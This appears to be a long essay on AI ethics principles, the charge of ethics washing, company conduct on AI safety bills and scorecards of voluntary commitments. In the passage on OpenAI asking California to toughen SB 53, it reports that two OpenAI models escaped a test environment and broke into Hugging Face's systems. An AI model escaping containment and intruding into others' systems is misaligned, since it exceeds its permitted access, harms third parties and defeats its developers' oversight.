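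Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of the ten principles, which would fit easily into the counts from 2019. Four of them are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, that power should be accountable, and that human accountability must hold where the stakes are highest. Three more concern AI's purpose: serving people and the environment, creating fulfilling work, and widening access to education. An eighth describes prudence at the frontier as common sense. The other two set no requirements. One describes AI as an essential engine of human progress, and the other extends the principles to the physical world.

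None of the ten headlines mentions privacy, which 17 of Hagendorff's 21 earlier guidelines covered. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text asks developers to address "potential existential risks", a subject Hagendorff found missing from those guidelines seven years earlier.

Each headline has practical implications that come closer to specifying conduct. One, which Thesis9 takes from Politico's reporting, is that people should be able to appeal to a human if AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision in a field such as health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check whether a particular hospital or court offers such an appeal. But hospitals, courts and schools would have to provide most of these appeals, while the companies at the palace mainly build the models and the chips.

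Reports conflict on who signed the principles. Ditchley says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but does not call any of these companies a signatory. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in describing Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The account from Ditchley, the publisher, is the safest guide, and it suggests that the companies helped write the principles but may not have formally promised anything. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said the company welcomed them. Critics will find it harder to accuse a company of breaking its word if it only helped draft the principles and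 welcomed the result.

There is less doubt that the principles lack legal force. Ditchley said they were meant to set out values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9 adds that they carry no penalties and that no organisation monitors compliance, though LaCasse says it is unclear whether they are binding. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. The King seemed to want something firmer, as he spoke of obligations on everyone and hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation".

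According to Thesis9, the principles are indirectly useful because journalists and campaigners can quote them back at a company that, for example, removes every route to a human appeal. This is plausible, and would make misconduct slightly riskier for companies. It works best for the few implications that name an act. A critic would struggle to embarrass a developer for lacking prudence, since a developer can describe almost any release as prudent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

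That same week, American officials were asking for something much easier to check. LaCasse reports that a White House task force and the leading developers had agreed on deadlines for four commitments dating from September. The developers are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown, so these commitments may be no better enforced than the King's principles, but a reporter can ask each company on 1 January to name its outside evaluator.

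## The charge of ethics washing and the replies to it

A company gets good publicity at little risk when it helps draft a set of principles and welcomes the result but signs nothing. Critics have called such behaviour ethics washing since about 2018. The term copies "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet but mainly wanted to cut laundry bills. Peter Seele and Mario Schultz (2022) compared the two practices and preferred the word "machinewashing". They argued that misleading claims are harder to expose in AI, since anyone can see an oil spill but few people can tell whether an algorithm is biased. They also counted covert lobbying against stricter rules as machinewashing.

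The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) divided the practice into five abuses. An organisation may shop around for principles that fit what it already does, make superficial or misleading claims about its ethics, or use talk of ethics to delay or replace good legislation. It may also move dubious research to countries with weaker rules, or make less effort where it expects less reward for behaving well.

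People who accuse a company of ethics washing usually mean that it adopted principles to improve its image, that the principles mislead the public, and that they delay or weaken regulation. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt principles to improve their image | Internal discussions; effort that follows publicity and not risk |
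| Principles mislead the public | What people believe about a company after reading its principles, compared with what it does |
| Principles delay or weaken regulation | Lawmakers who held back because companies had made promises |

### Motive

Companies rarely publish the discussions that led them to adopt principles, so most claims about their motives are inferences. Kevin Roose reported for the New York Times in 2019 that executives at Davos praised "human-centered AI" in public and told one another in private that they were racing to automate their workforces. That suggests some of them were insincere about jobs, but it doesn't show why their companies had published principles. De Laat thought some of the 24 companies he studied may well have hoped to delay or weaken regulation. He inferred this from the usual purpose of self-regulation, not from anything the companies had written.

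A bad motive can also lead to good conduct. A guest who reuses a towel saves the same amount of water whatever the hotel's motive. De Laat found that half of his 24 companies had produced no training materials or software to put their principles into practice. But Google, Microsoft and IBM had built and given away tools for detecting bias, explaining predictions and protecting data, and he concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not fit them. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, leave intentions out of their definition because they want outsiders to be able to judge a company, and outsiders can observe only what it does.

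A company's motive still helps predict what it will do later. A company that mainly wants a good image will tend to spend money on safeguards that outsiders can see and to lose interest when public attention fades, while one that worries about the danger itself has a reason to continue. An outsider who could compare a company's visible and hidden work would learn more about its motives than from anything its executives say.

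### Whether principles mislead the public

Many AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe patients a legal duty of care. Their profession has long-standing norms and tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and doctors who violate the norms can be struck off or sued. AI developers have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect, and engineers have no licence that could be revoked for ignoring a principle. Readers who recognise the principles from medicine may wrongly assume that AI development has similar institutions to support them.

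Luke Munn (2022) went further and called AI principles useless. He argued that they are too vague and contested to mean much, that they are isolated from an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics, and that companies face no consequences for disregarding them. Björn Lundgren (2023) defended guidelines against this kind of criticism, and there is a good case for his position. A guideline that anyone is free to ignore can still help people who already want to act well work out what to consider.

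This is a good defence of guidelines as advice to developers, but a weaker one when a company publishes principles to reassure the public, because the public needs some reason to think the company will follow them. Principles that are useful to engineers can therefore still mislead customers.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained some form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his former job title at Uber. In 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

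The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors, which led Wilfley and colleagues to suggest that academic partners give the company more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. They concluded that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into a more technical idea of safety, at the expense of questions about justice and about the communities AI affects. They also said their results showed significant ethics washing.

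The word counts support the conclusion about vocabulary much better than the one about ethics washing. If ethics washing means advertising ethics without practising it, a company that hardly mentions ethics does little of it. Critics would have to show that OpenAI advertises safety without practising it, and Wilfley and colleagues leave the comparison with practice to future research. They also did not ask readers how they understood the articles. Raw counts can mislead too. "Policy" appeared most often on the website in 2017, mostly because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error.

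### Google's council and symbolic ethics offices

A company can also mislead people by setting up a body to oversee its principles. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its eight members included Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter calling for James's removal over her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

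The council ended in a quarrel over its membership, but Biddle and colleagues are more concerned with its structure. The members were unpaid volunteers from outside Google who were to meet four times a year, and the company's engineers could have ignored their recommendations, so even a council that everyone admired would have had little influence over what Google built.

Biddle and colleagues use a 1971 theory of power within organisations to tell a symbolic ethics office from a real one. By their account, an office has power if it helps the organisation cope with important uncertainties, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if its work is so tied to other departments' work that closing it would quickly disrupt them. An office with rare expertise that had to approve every model before release would probably qualify. Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether an office can refuse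 a project and whether it ever has. Several companies have advertised ethics offices and later closed them without much disruption, which Biddle and colleagues take as evidence that those offices were never central.

They think an office is likely to gain this kind of power only under pressure, which might come from customers and campaigners, from governments, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and hard-to-replace staff. All of these kinds of pressure are hard to sustain, particularly since the public can seldom find out what a company is doing.

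Even a powerful ethics office can serve ethics washing. It may be too small for a large company, or managers may skip its reviews when a deadline is close. It may also enforce some rules conscientiously, such as consent from research subjects, while covering up misconduct elsewhere. Biddle and colleagues accept all this, so their test determines only whether an office is merely symbolic, not whether the company is honest.

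The test is also a bit too strict about weak offices. Biddle and colleagues consider an office that only puts up posters about social responsibility, and grant that the posters might lead some researchers to think about harms they would otherwise have overlooked. They still class the office as performative because it has no power. But if the posters change what researchers build, the office has had a real effect, however small. ATEAC might have had a similar effect, but it never met, so the case against it rests only on its design.

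Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer questions about how its ethics office affects its products. They treat a refusal as some evidence of ethics washing, though they allow that the inference could be wrong in a given case. This seems reasonable for questions such as whether the office has ever blocked a project, but it is less fair for security details, which a careful company may have good reason to keep secret.

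### Ethics in place of law

The most serious version of the charge concerns regulation, because weaker laws would affect people who have never read a company's principles. Ben Wagner (2018) saw ethics as the new form of industry self-regulation, convenient for companies and for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. But he also proposed conditions that serious ethical commitments should meet, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

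Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher, made the charge of ethics washing as one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. He had worked on a list of "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, the group dropped the phrase because many members from industry wanted a more positive message. He concluded that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay effective regulation, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

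De Laat counts only 12 of the 52 members as coming from firms, so companies could not have outvoted everyone else on their own. The guidelines also did not prevent a law. Five years later, the EU's AI Act banned some forms of social scoring, though it does not cover military systems. The EU might have acted sooner without the guidelines, but the group's work may also have helped lead to the act.

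Rodrigo Ochigame (2019), who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies had promoted and funded academic research on "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. In Ochigame's account, which is more precise than most about what the companies wanted, they would accept voluntary ethics and moderate laws requiring technical adjustments that did little harm to profits, but would fight laws that restricted or banned a profitable technology.

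De Laat's findings fit this quite well, although he drew a kinder conclusion. Starting in mid-2018, Microsoft, IBM and then Google publicly said they would cooperate with regulation, and about ten of his 24 companies eventually called for it. He inferred that company principles had not softened or delayed regulation. But most of the ten wanted laws to focus on high-risk uses of AI, a middle course between no regulation and outright bans, which is what Ochigame would have predicted. He was also writing in 2021, before the main fights over laws for frontier models.

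Elettra Bietti (2020) warned against the opposite mistake, which she called "ethics bashing". Some critics equated ethics with company codes and advisory boards, and so dismissed moral philosophy along with them. This concedes too much to companies. Someone who says that facial recognition should be illegal, or that a law protects the wrong people, is making a moral argument, and a company's misuse of the word "ethics" does not weaken it. Bietti's reply does not answer Wagner's main worry, since he objected to using ethics as a substitute for law, not to moral reasoning. It is a stronger reply to those who infer from the failings of company codes that ethics has nothing to contribute.

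### What companies said about actual bills

Companies with safety pledges have since had to take positions on specific laws. In May 2024, the five companies in the table below all signed the Seoul commitments. That summer, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. The positions in the table come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies.

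| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No support until it became law | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed by an industry group representing it | Opposed by an industry group it belongs to |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed by an industry group it belongs to |
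| xAI | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk | No public stance | No public stance |

A company's signature in Seoul was thus a poor guide to its position on SB 1047 three months later. OpenAI argued that the bill's requirements, such as outside evaluations and incident reporting, would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Google and Meta also argued that the bill would hinder innovation. A company can promise to do something and oppose a law requiring it without contradiction, for example because the law is badly drafted or creates liability for honest mistakes. But opposition to outside evaluation itself is harder to reconcile with a public commitment to safety.

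California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but sets no particular safety standard. The companies' opposition may well have contributed to both the delay and the milder law, but this doesn't show that their pledges did. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them, and he could have made the same objection if no company had signed a pledge in Seoul.

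A 2025 letter from OpenAI to Newsom is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI urged California to avoid duplicating safety frameworks that the federal government and American allies were already advancing. The United States had no general federal law on frontier models at the time, so the company was in part offering softer arrangements as a reason for a state to do less, which is the mechanism Wagner described. It is unclear whether the argument persuaded anyone, and SB 53 became law within weeks.

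The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that AI companies' safety rhetoric outpaces their behaviour. Its reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. They saw the sharpest contrast at Google, where DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, often speaks about the dangers of AI while the company is "largely uncooperative on policy". They also criticised OpenAI's links to Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to start. The fund has raised more than $125 million and opposes, among other things, mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says that it does not directly finance any such fund.

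The institute is itself a party to these debates. It campaigns for stricter regulation, and one of its seven reviewers was the head of Encode, an advocacy group that does the same. Its report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's conduct on SB 53, describing the company as having opposed the bill in one place and as having taken no public stance in another. Still, most of the positions in the table are on the public record, and they support a narrower version of the finding for Google and OpenAI. The case against xAI is weaker because the company has mostly kept quiet about legislation.

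Supporting a bill doesn't prove sincerity either. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, has argued that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to obtain regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. On that view, Anthropic's endorsements would be as self-interested as Google's opposition. The charge is difficult to test, because a law that a company sincerely thinks necessary may also hurt its rivals. A more useful test is how the company responds to a proposal that would burden the company itself. Illinois's law requires independent audits, which few developers had arranged voluntarily, so the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence of sincerity. The two companies have since disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google,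 OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Hypocrisy as a lever

When a company advertises its ethics, critics can judge it by its claims. Biddle and colleagues argue that investigating such claims also pressures companies to live up to them, and can give an ethics office power it would otherwise lack. If so, even insincere principles could be useful. Two episodes from 2026 suggest how much good they can do.

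In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI law. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no rule had required OpenAI to disclose the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, welcomed the request but found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules.

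It is hard to credit the critics with OpenAI's change of position, since the break-in gave the company a strong reason to act. The Next Web adds that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if California did not change the law. OpenAI could have shown that it wanted the monitoring for its own sake by promising to do it anyway, though a company may reasonably want its rivals to bear the same costs.

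The other episode better fits the idea of a lever. In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

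Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and safety advocates compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Shakeel Hashim objected in the publication Transformer that Anthropic's version made dangerous models much harder to block and let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

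Anthropic's reputation seems to have made the criticism worse. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a developer long seen as the one promoting safety and now on the defensive. The draft would probably have surprised nobody if it had come from a company that had always opposed regulation. Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws had not been precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

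That is a real concession, but it doesn't address Hashim's two main objections. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language at the request of policymakers and left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it will settle for, and that Anthropic was offering to fix details while missing the central problem.

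Anthropic had promoted the ideas behind the draft in public for months, but it had shared the draft itself with only a few congressional offices. Critics and other outsiders could examine the exact text, including the state-law wording that Anthropic agreed to rewrite, only because someone leaked the draft.

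## What happens to principles inside companies

Outsiders mostly have to rely on employees to learn what a company does with its principles after publishing them. Employees who have talked to researchers and reporters describe similar obstacles. Often no one is responsible for applying a principle, and no one can say what would count as meeting it. The work may have no budget, or the people doing it may have no power to delay a launch.

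### Decoupling

Sociologists described this pattern in other organisations long before anyone wrote AI principles. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and policies because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often suit a particular job badly, and following them strictly would slow people down. Organisations commonly respond by decoupling, or letting a lasting gap open between formal policy and daily practice.

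Organisations maintain the gap between their stated goals and their actual work by keeping the goals vague, delegating to professionals and avoiding measurement of results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies usually accept the stated goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A company can therefore end up with unused principles even if everyone who drafted them was sincere.

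Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling fits AI principles quite well. They expected decoupling where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge, and few customers can tell whether a model is fair. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that decoupling includes both gaps between policy and practice and cases where an organisation carries out a policy faithfully without achieving its aim. Suppose two lenders promise fair software. The first never tests its models for bias. The second tests every model before launch but compares only men with women, so it misses that its models reject creditworthy people from certain neighbourhoods. An inspector who asks for test records would catch the first lender but pass the second.

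Bromley and Powell thought this second kind of decoupling had become more common because demands for transparency make it embarrassing for organizations to ignore their own policies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) consider AI ethics a likely case, since its results are hard to measure. If they are right, more scrutiny could lead companies to hold more reviews and train more staff without making their products much better.

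### Whether a code changes developers' choices

A principle can affect a product only if some employee acts differently because of it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

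Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any dilemma. In one dilemma, a developer could either download data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to download the data, as did six of the 56 who didn't see it.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than interviews, but the experiment tested only whether a specific code adds anything to a general assurance, because both groups heard that the company cared about ethics. The groups were also small. On a dilemma that split the professionals evenly, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups, and could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 points or more. Participants also reported what they would do, with no real manager or deadline.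 In a real company, a code might matter less because of such pressures, or more because an employee could cite it to a manager.

Knowing about a scandal may improve ethical decisions more than reading a code of ethics does. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, but some of the other students did. However, the students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may already be more careful.

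Research on ordinary business codes is more encouraging. Kelley (2022), in *Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles*, reports that such codes change behaviour in most studies, though having a code isn't enough by itself. She knew of no study that had tested whether AI principles are effective, and considered the ACM experiment the closest. A convincing test would need a comparison group that resembles the adopters in other ways. A large company could create one by introducing ethics reviews to a few randomly chosen product teams at a time, then comparing faults and complaints across teams.

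### How principles lose to launch dates

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four others worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but ran into trouble when ethics work threatened to take time or money from a product.

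Responsibility was often unclear. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company, though, for racial bias in its algorithms. Some product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships. An intern called James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already attempted.

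Success was also hard to define. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers wanted to know whether the passing score was 80 percent or 85. There was often no clear answer, in law or elsewhere. The company already had targets for revenue and user numbers, and anyone who wanted to slow a product down had to argue against them with equally firm numbers. James's team was supposed to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that concrete during his internship.

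Money was a related problem. A fairness evaluation takes staff time, and fixing a biased dataset may mean paying people to relabel it. If nobody had budgeted for this work, the ethics staff had to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own funds.

Product managers also controlled the schedule. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, close to launch, when a serious objection was hardest to accommodate. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it.

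A company's formal review board doesn't always get to evaluate a model before release, because it has little control over a partner's launches. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, former OpenAI researcher Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model.

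It is unclear how common these obstacles are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been too afraid to talk. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, states that relatively few companies have institutionalised meaningful change, but 25 interviews can't establish what proportion have.

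Other research supports this but isn't conclusive. Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues interviewed managers and executives for *Bridging the gap* and found that companies had implemented AI principles less widely than one might expect. In a survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, 80 percent had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure doesn't show how often clients ignored recommendations, since it would include an auditor whose clients ignored only one in twenty.

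### What financial companies had in place

Between December 2019 and July 2020, Kelley interviewed 49 people who worked with AI at 24 financial companies in 11 countries. From the interviews, she identified eleven components that employees thought could help a company put its principles into effect. Seven were already familiar from research on business codes, and the last four in the table were new.

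| Component | What employees reported |
|---|---|
| Communication | 27 of the 49 said clear and relevant wording mattered |
| Management support | About 60% mentioned the importance of support from local managers |
| Training | About two-thirds of the companies had a programme |
| Ethics officer or committee | A quarter said one person was responsible for the principles, the rest a group |
| Reporting mechanism | Nearly all would report malicious breaches to a whistleblower line, but they knew of no formal route for accidental ones |
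| Enforcement | About a quarter of the companies used audits, and nobody knew of a reward specific to AI ethics |
| Measurement | Three employees, each at a different company, said their company measured adherence |
| Technical processes | Just over half mentioned checklists or similar guidance, in use or in development |
| Technical infrastructure | About a quarter of the companies had a complete list of their AI projects |
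| Organisational structure | About half worked in companies with a central AI team, and said this helped |
| Interdisciplinary approach | Almost 80% said it was important to involve outside experts |

Employees at these companies could mostly name a person or group responsible for the principles, but the companies were much weaker on measurement. Most also lacked a full list of the AI they were using, so they couldn't apply their principles to systems they had lost track of.

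Even the companies that measured adherence mainly counted activity. One executive described tracking how many people completed the training, how many projects went through a self-assessment, and what decisions followed. A manager at another company counted the people trained and certified. Such figures can show that a company acts on its policy, but not whether its customers get fairer decisions. A Canadian manager called his own bank's training and publicity "a signal" that was not effective.

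Kelley measured opinions about what works, and she classed a component as important if more than half the employees discussed it. Nearly half the employees worked in Canada, and she found many through AI ethics leaders, who probably recommended colleagues with an interest in the subject. Banks are also used to regulators and internal auditors, so they may find it easier than a software company to add a check for AI. The table is a reasonable list of things to try, but it can't show which would change a lending decision.

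### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A promise of resources should be easier to check than a promise of fairness, because resources can be counted. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power used to train and run AI models. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as saying that this was "not a small amount".

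Less than a year later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the company's computing power. Its allotment came from the regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

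The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Some feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back from former employees who criticised it. OODA Loop, a technology news site, carried a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources. But Leike also wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence for a shortage is therefore strong, but the exact amount of compute the team received is unknown.

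It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI clearly fell short on the first reading, but on the last, a team receiving 2 percent would have been on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the full 20 percent would amount to 4 percent of the new total. If OpenAI had promised a fixed amount for each quarter, the team could have pointed to a breach within months.

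The team's share of compute also depended on office politics. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and after Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after that, though another said it had existed from the start. The sources agreed that only Sutskever had enough influence to win the team's arguments over compute. A budget that managers could not cut at will would have depended less on one person's standing.

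Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them apart. The move may have helped them influence the models OpenAI was building, but it also made the promise harder to check, because there was no longer a separate team whose compute anyone could compare with the 20 percent.

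The pledge may still have had some effect, since the team might have received even less without it. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle that.

### Reviews that changed products

Internal reviews sometimes change what a company builds. People whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams consulted them while a product was still an idea and their suggestions could shape it. One of them, Dave, found that teams often feared a fairer model would be less accurate, but that his suggestions didn't reduce accuracy in practice.

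Ethics staff sometimes persuaded colleagues by appealing to product quality rather than published principles. Kate, who had worked in AI ethics at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them that she would help them make a better product. This works well when bias makes the product worse, such as when a voice assistant misunderstands some customers' accents. It is less effective when a product serves its paying customers well but harms someone else.

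Some employees cite principles to resist work they dislike. A manager in Britain complained to Kelley that colleagues often brought up AI principles "as an excuse not to do something". The manager considered this illegitimate, but the principles still gave those colleagues an argument.

Some reviews have also stopped products. Google adopted AI principles in 2018 after a staff protest over military work, and Reuters reported in 2021 that its cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. The reviewers worried that the system would reproduce racial and gender bias. Their refusal shows that they had power over at least one deal, but the principles may not have been decisive, since American law already prohibits discrimination in lending and Google might have declined for that reason alone.

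Microsoft went further in 2022 and withdrew features it was already selling. Alongside a new version of its internal standard for responsible AI, it announced that it would retire tools that claimed to infer people's emotions, age or gender from their faces. Such a standard is closer to an engineering requirement than a list of values is, and it gives reviewers something definite to enforce. But critics had attacked emotion recognition for years, so Microsoft may also have had commercial reasons to drop it.

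Outside measurement has a better-documented effect on products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The rates were highest for darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for a 2019 paper and found all three companies had substantially reduced those errors. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, made more errors on the same group than software from any of the three. The two sets of companies differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that publishing a company's error rates can get engineers to fix a problem.

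## Scoring company pledges against public evidence

People who score company pledges mostly rely on what the companies publish, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis software themselves. So the scores are fairly good evidence of how much each company discloses, but much weaker evidence of whether a pledge changed anything.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed scorecard covers the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. There were no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

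Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on all of them. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
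|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, or testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
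| Using AI on major social problems and educating the public | 3 | 35% |

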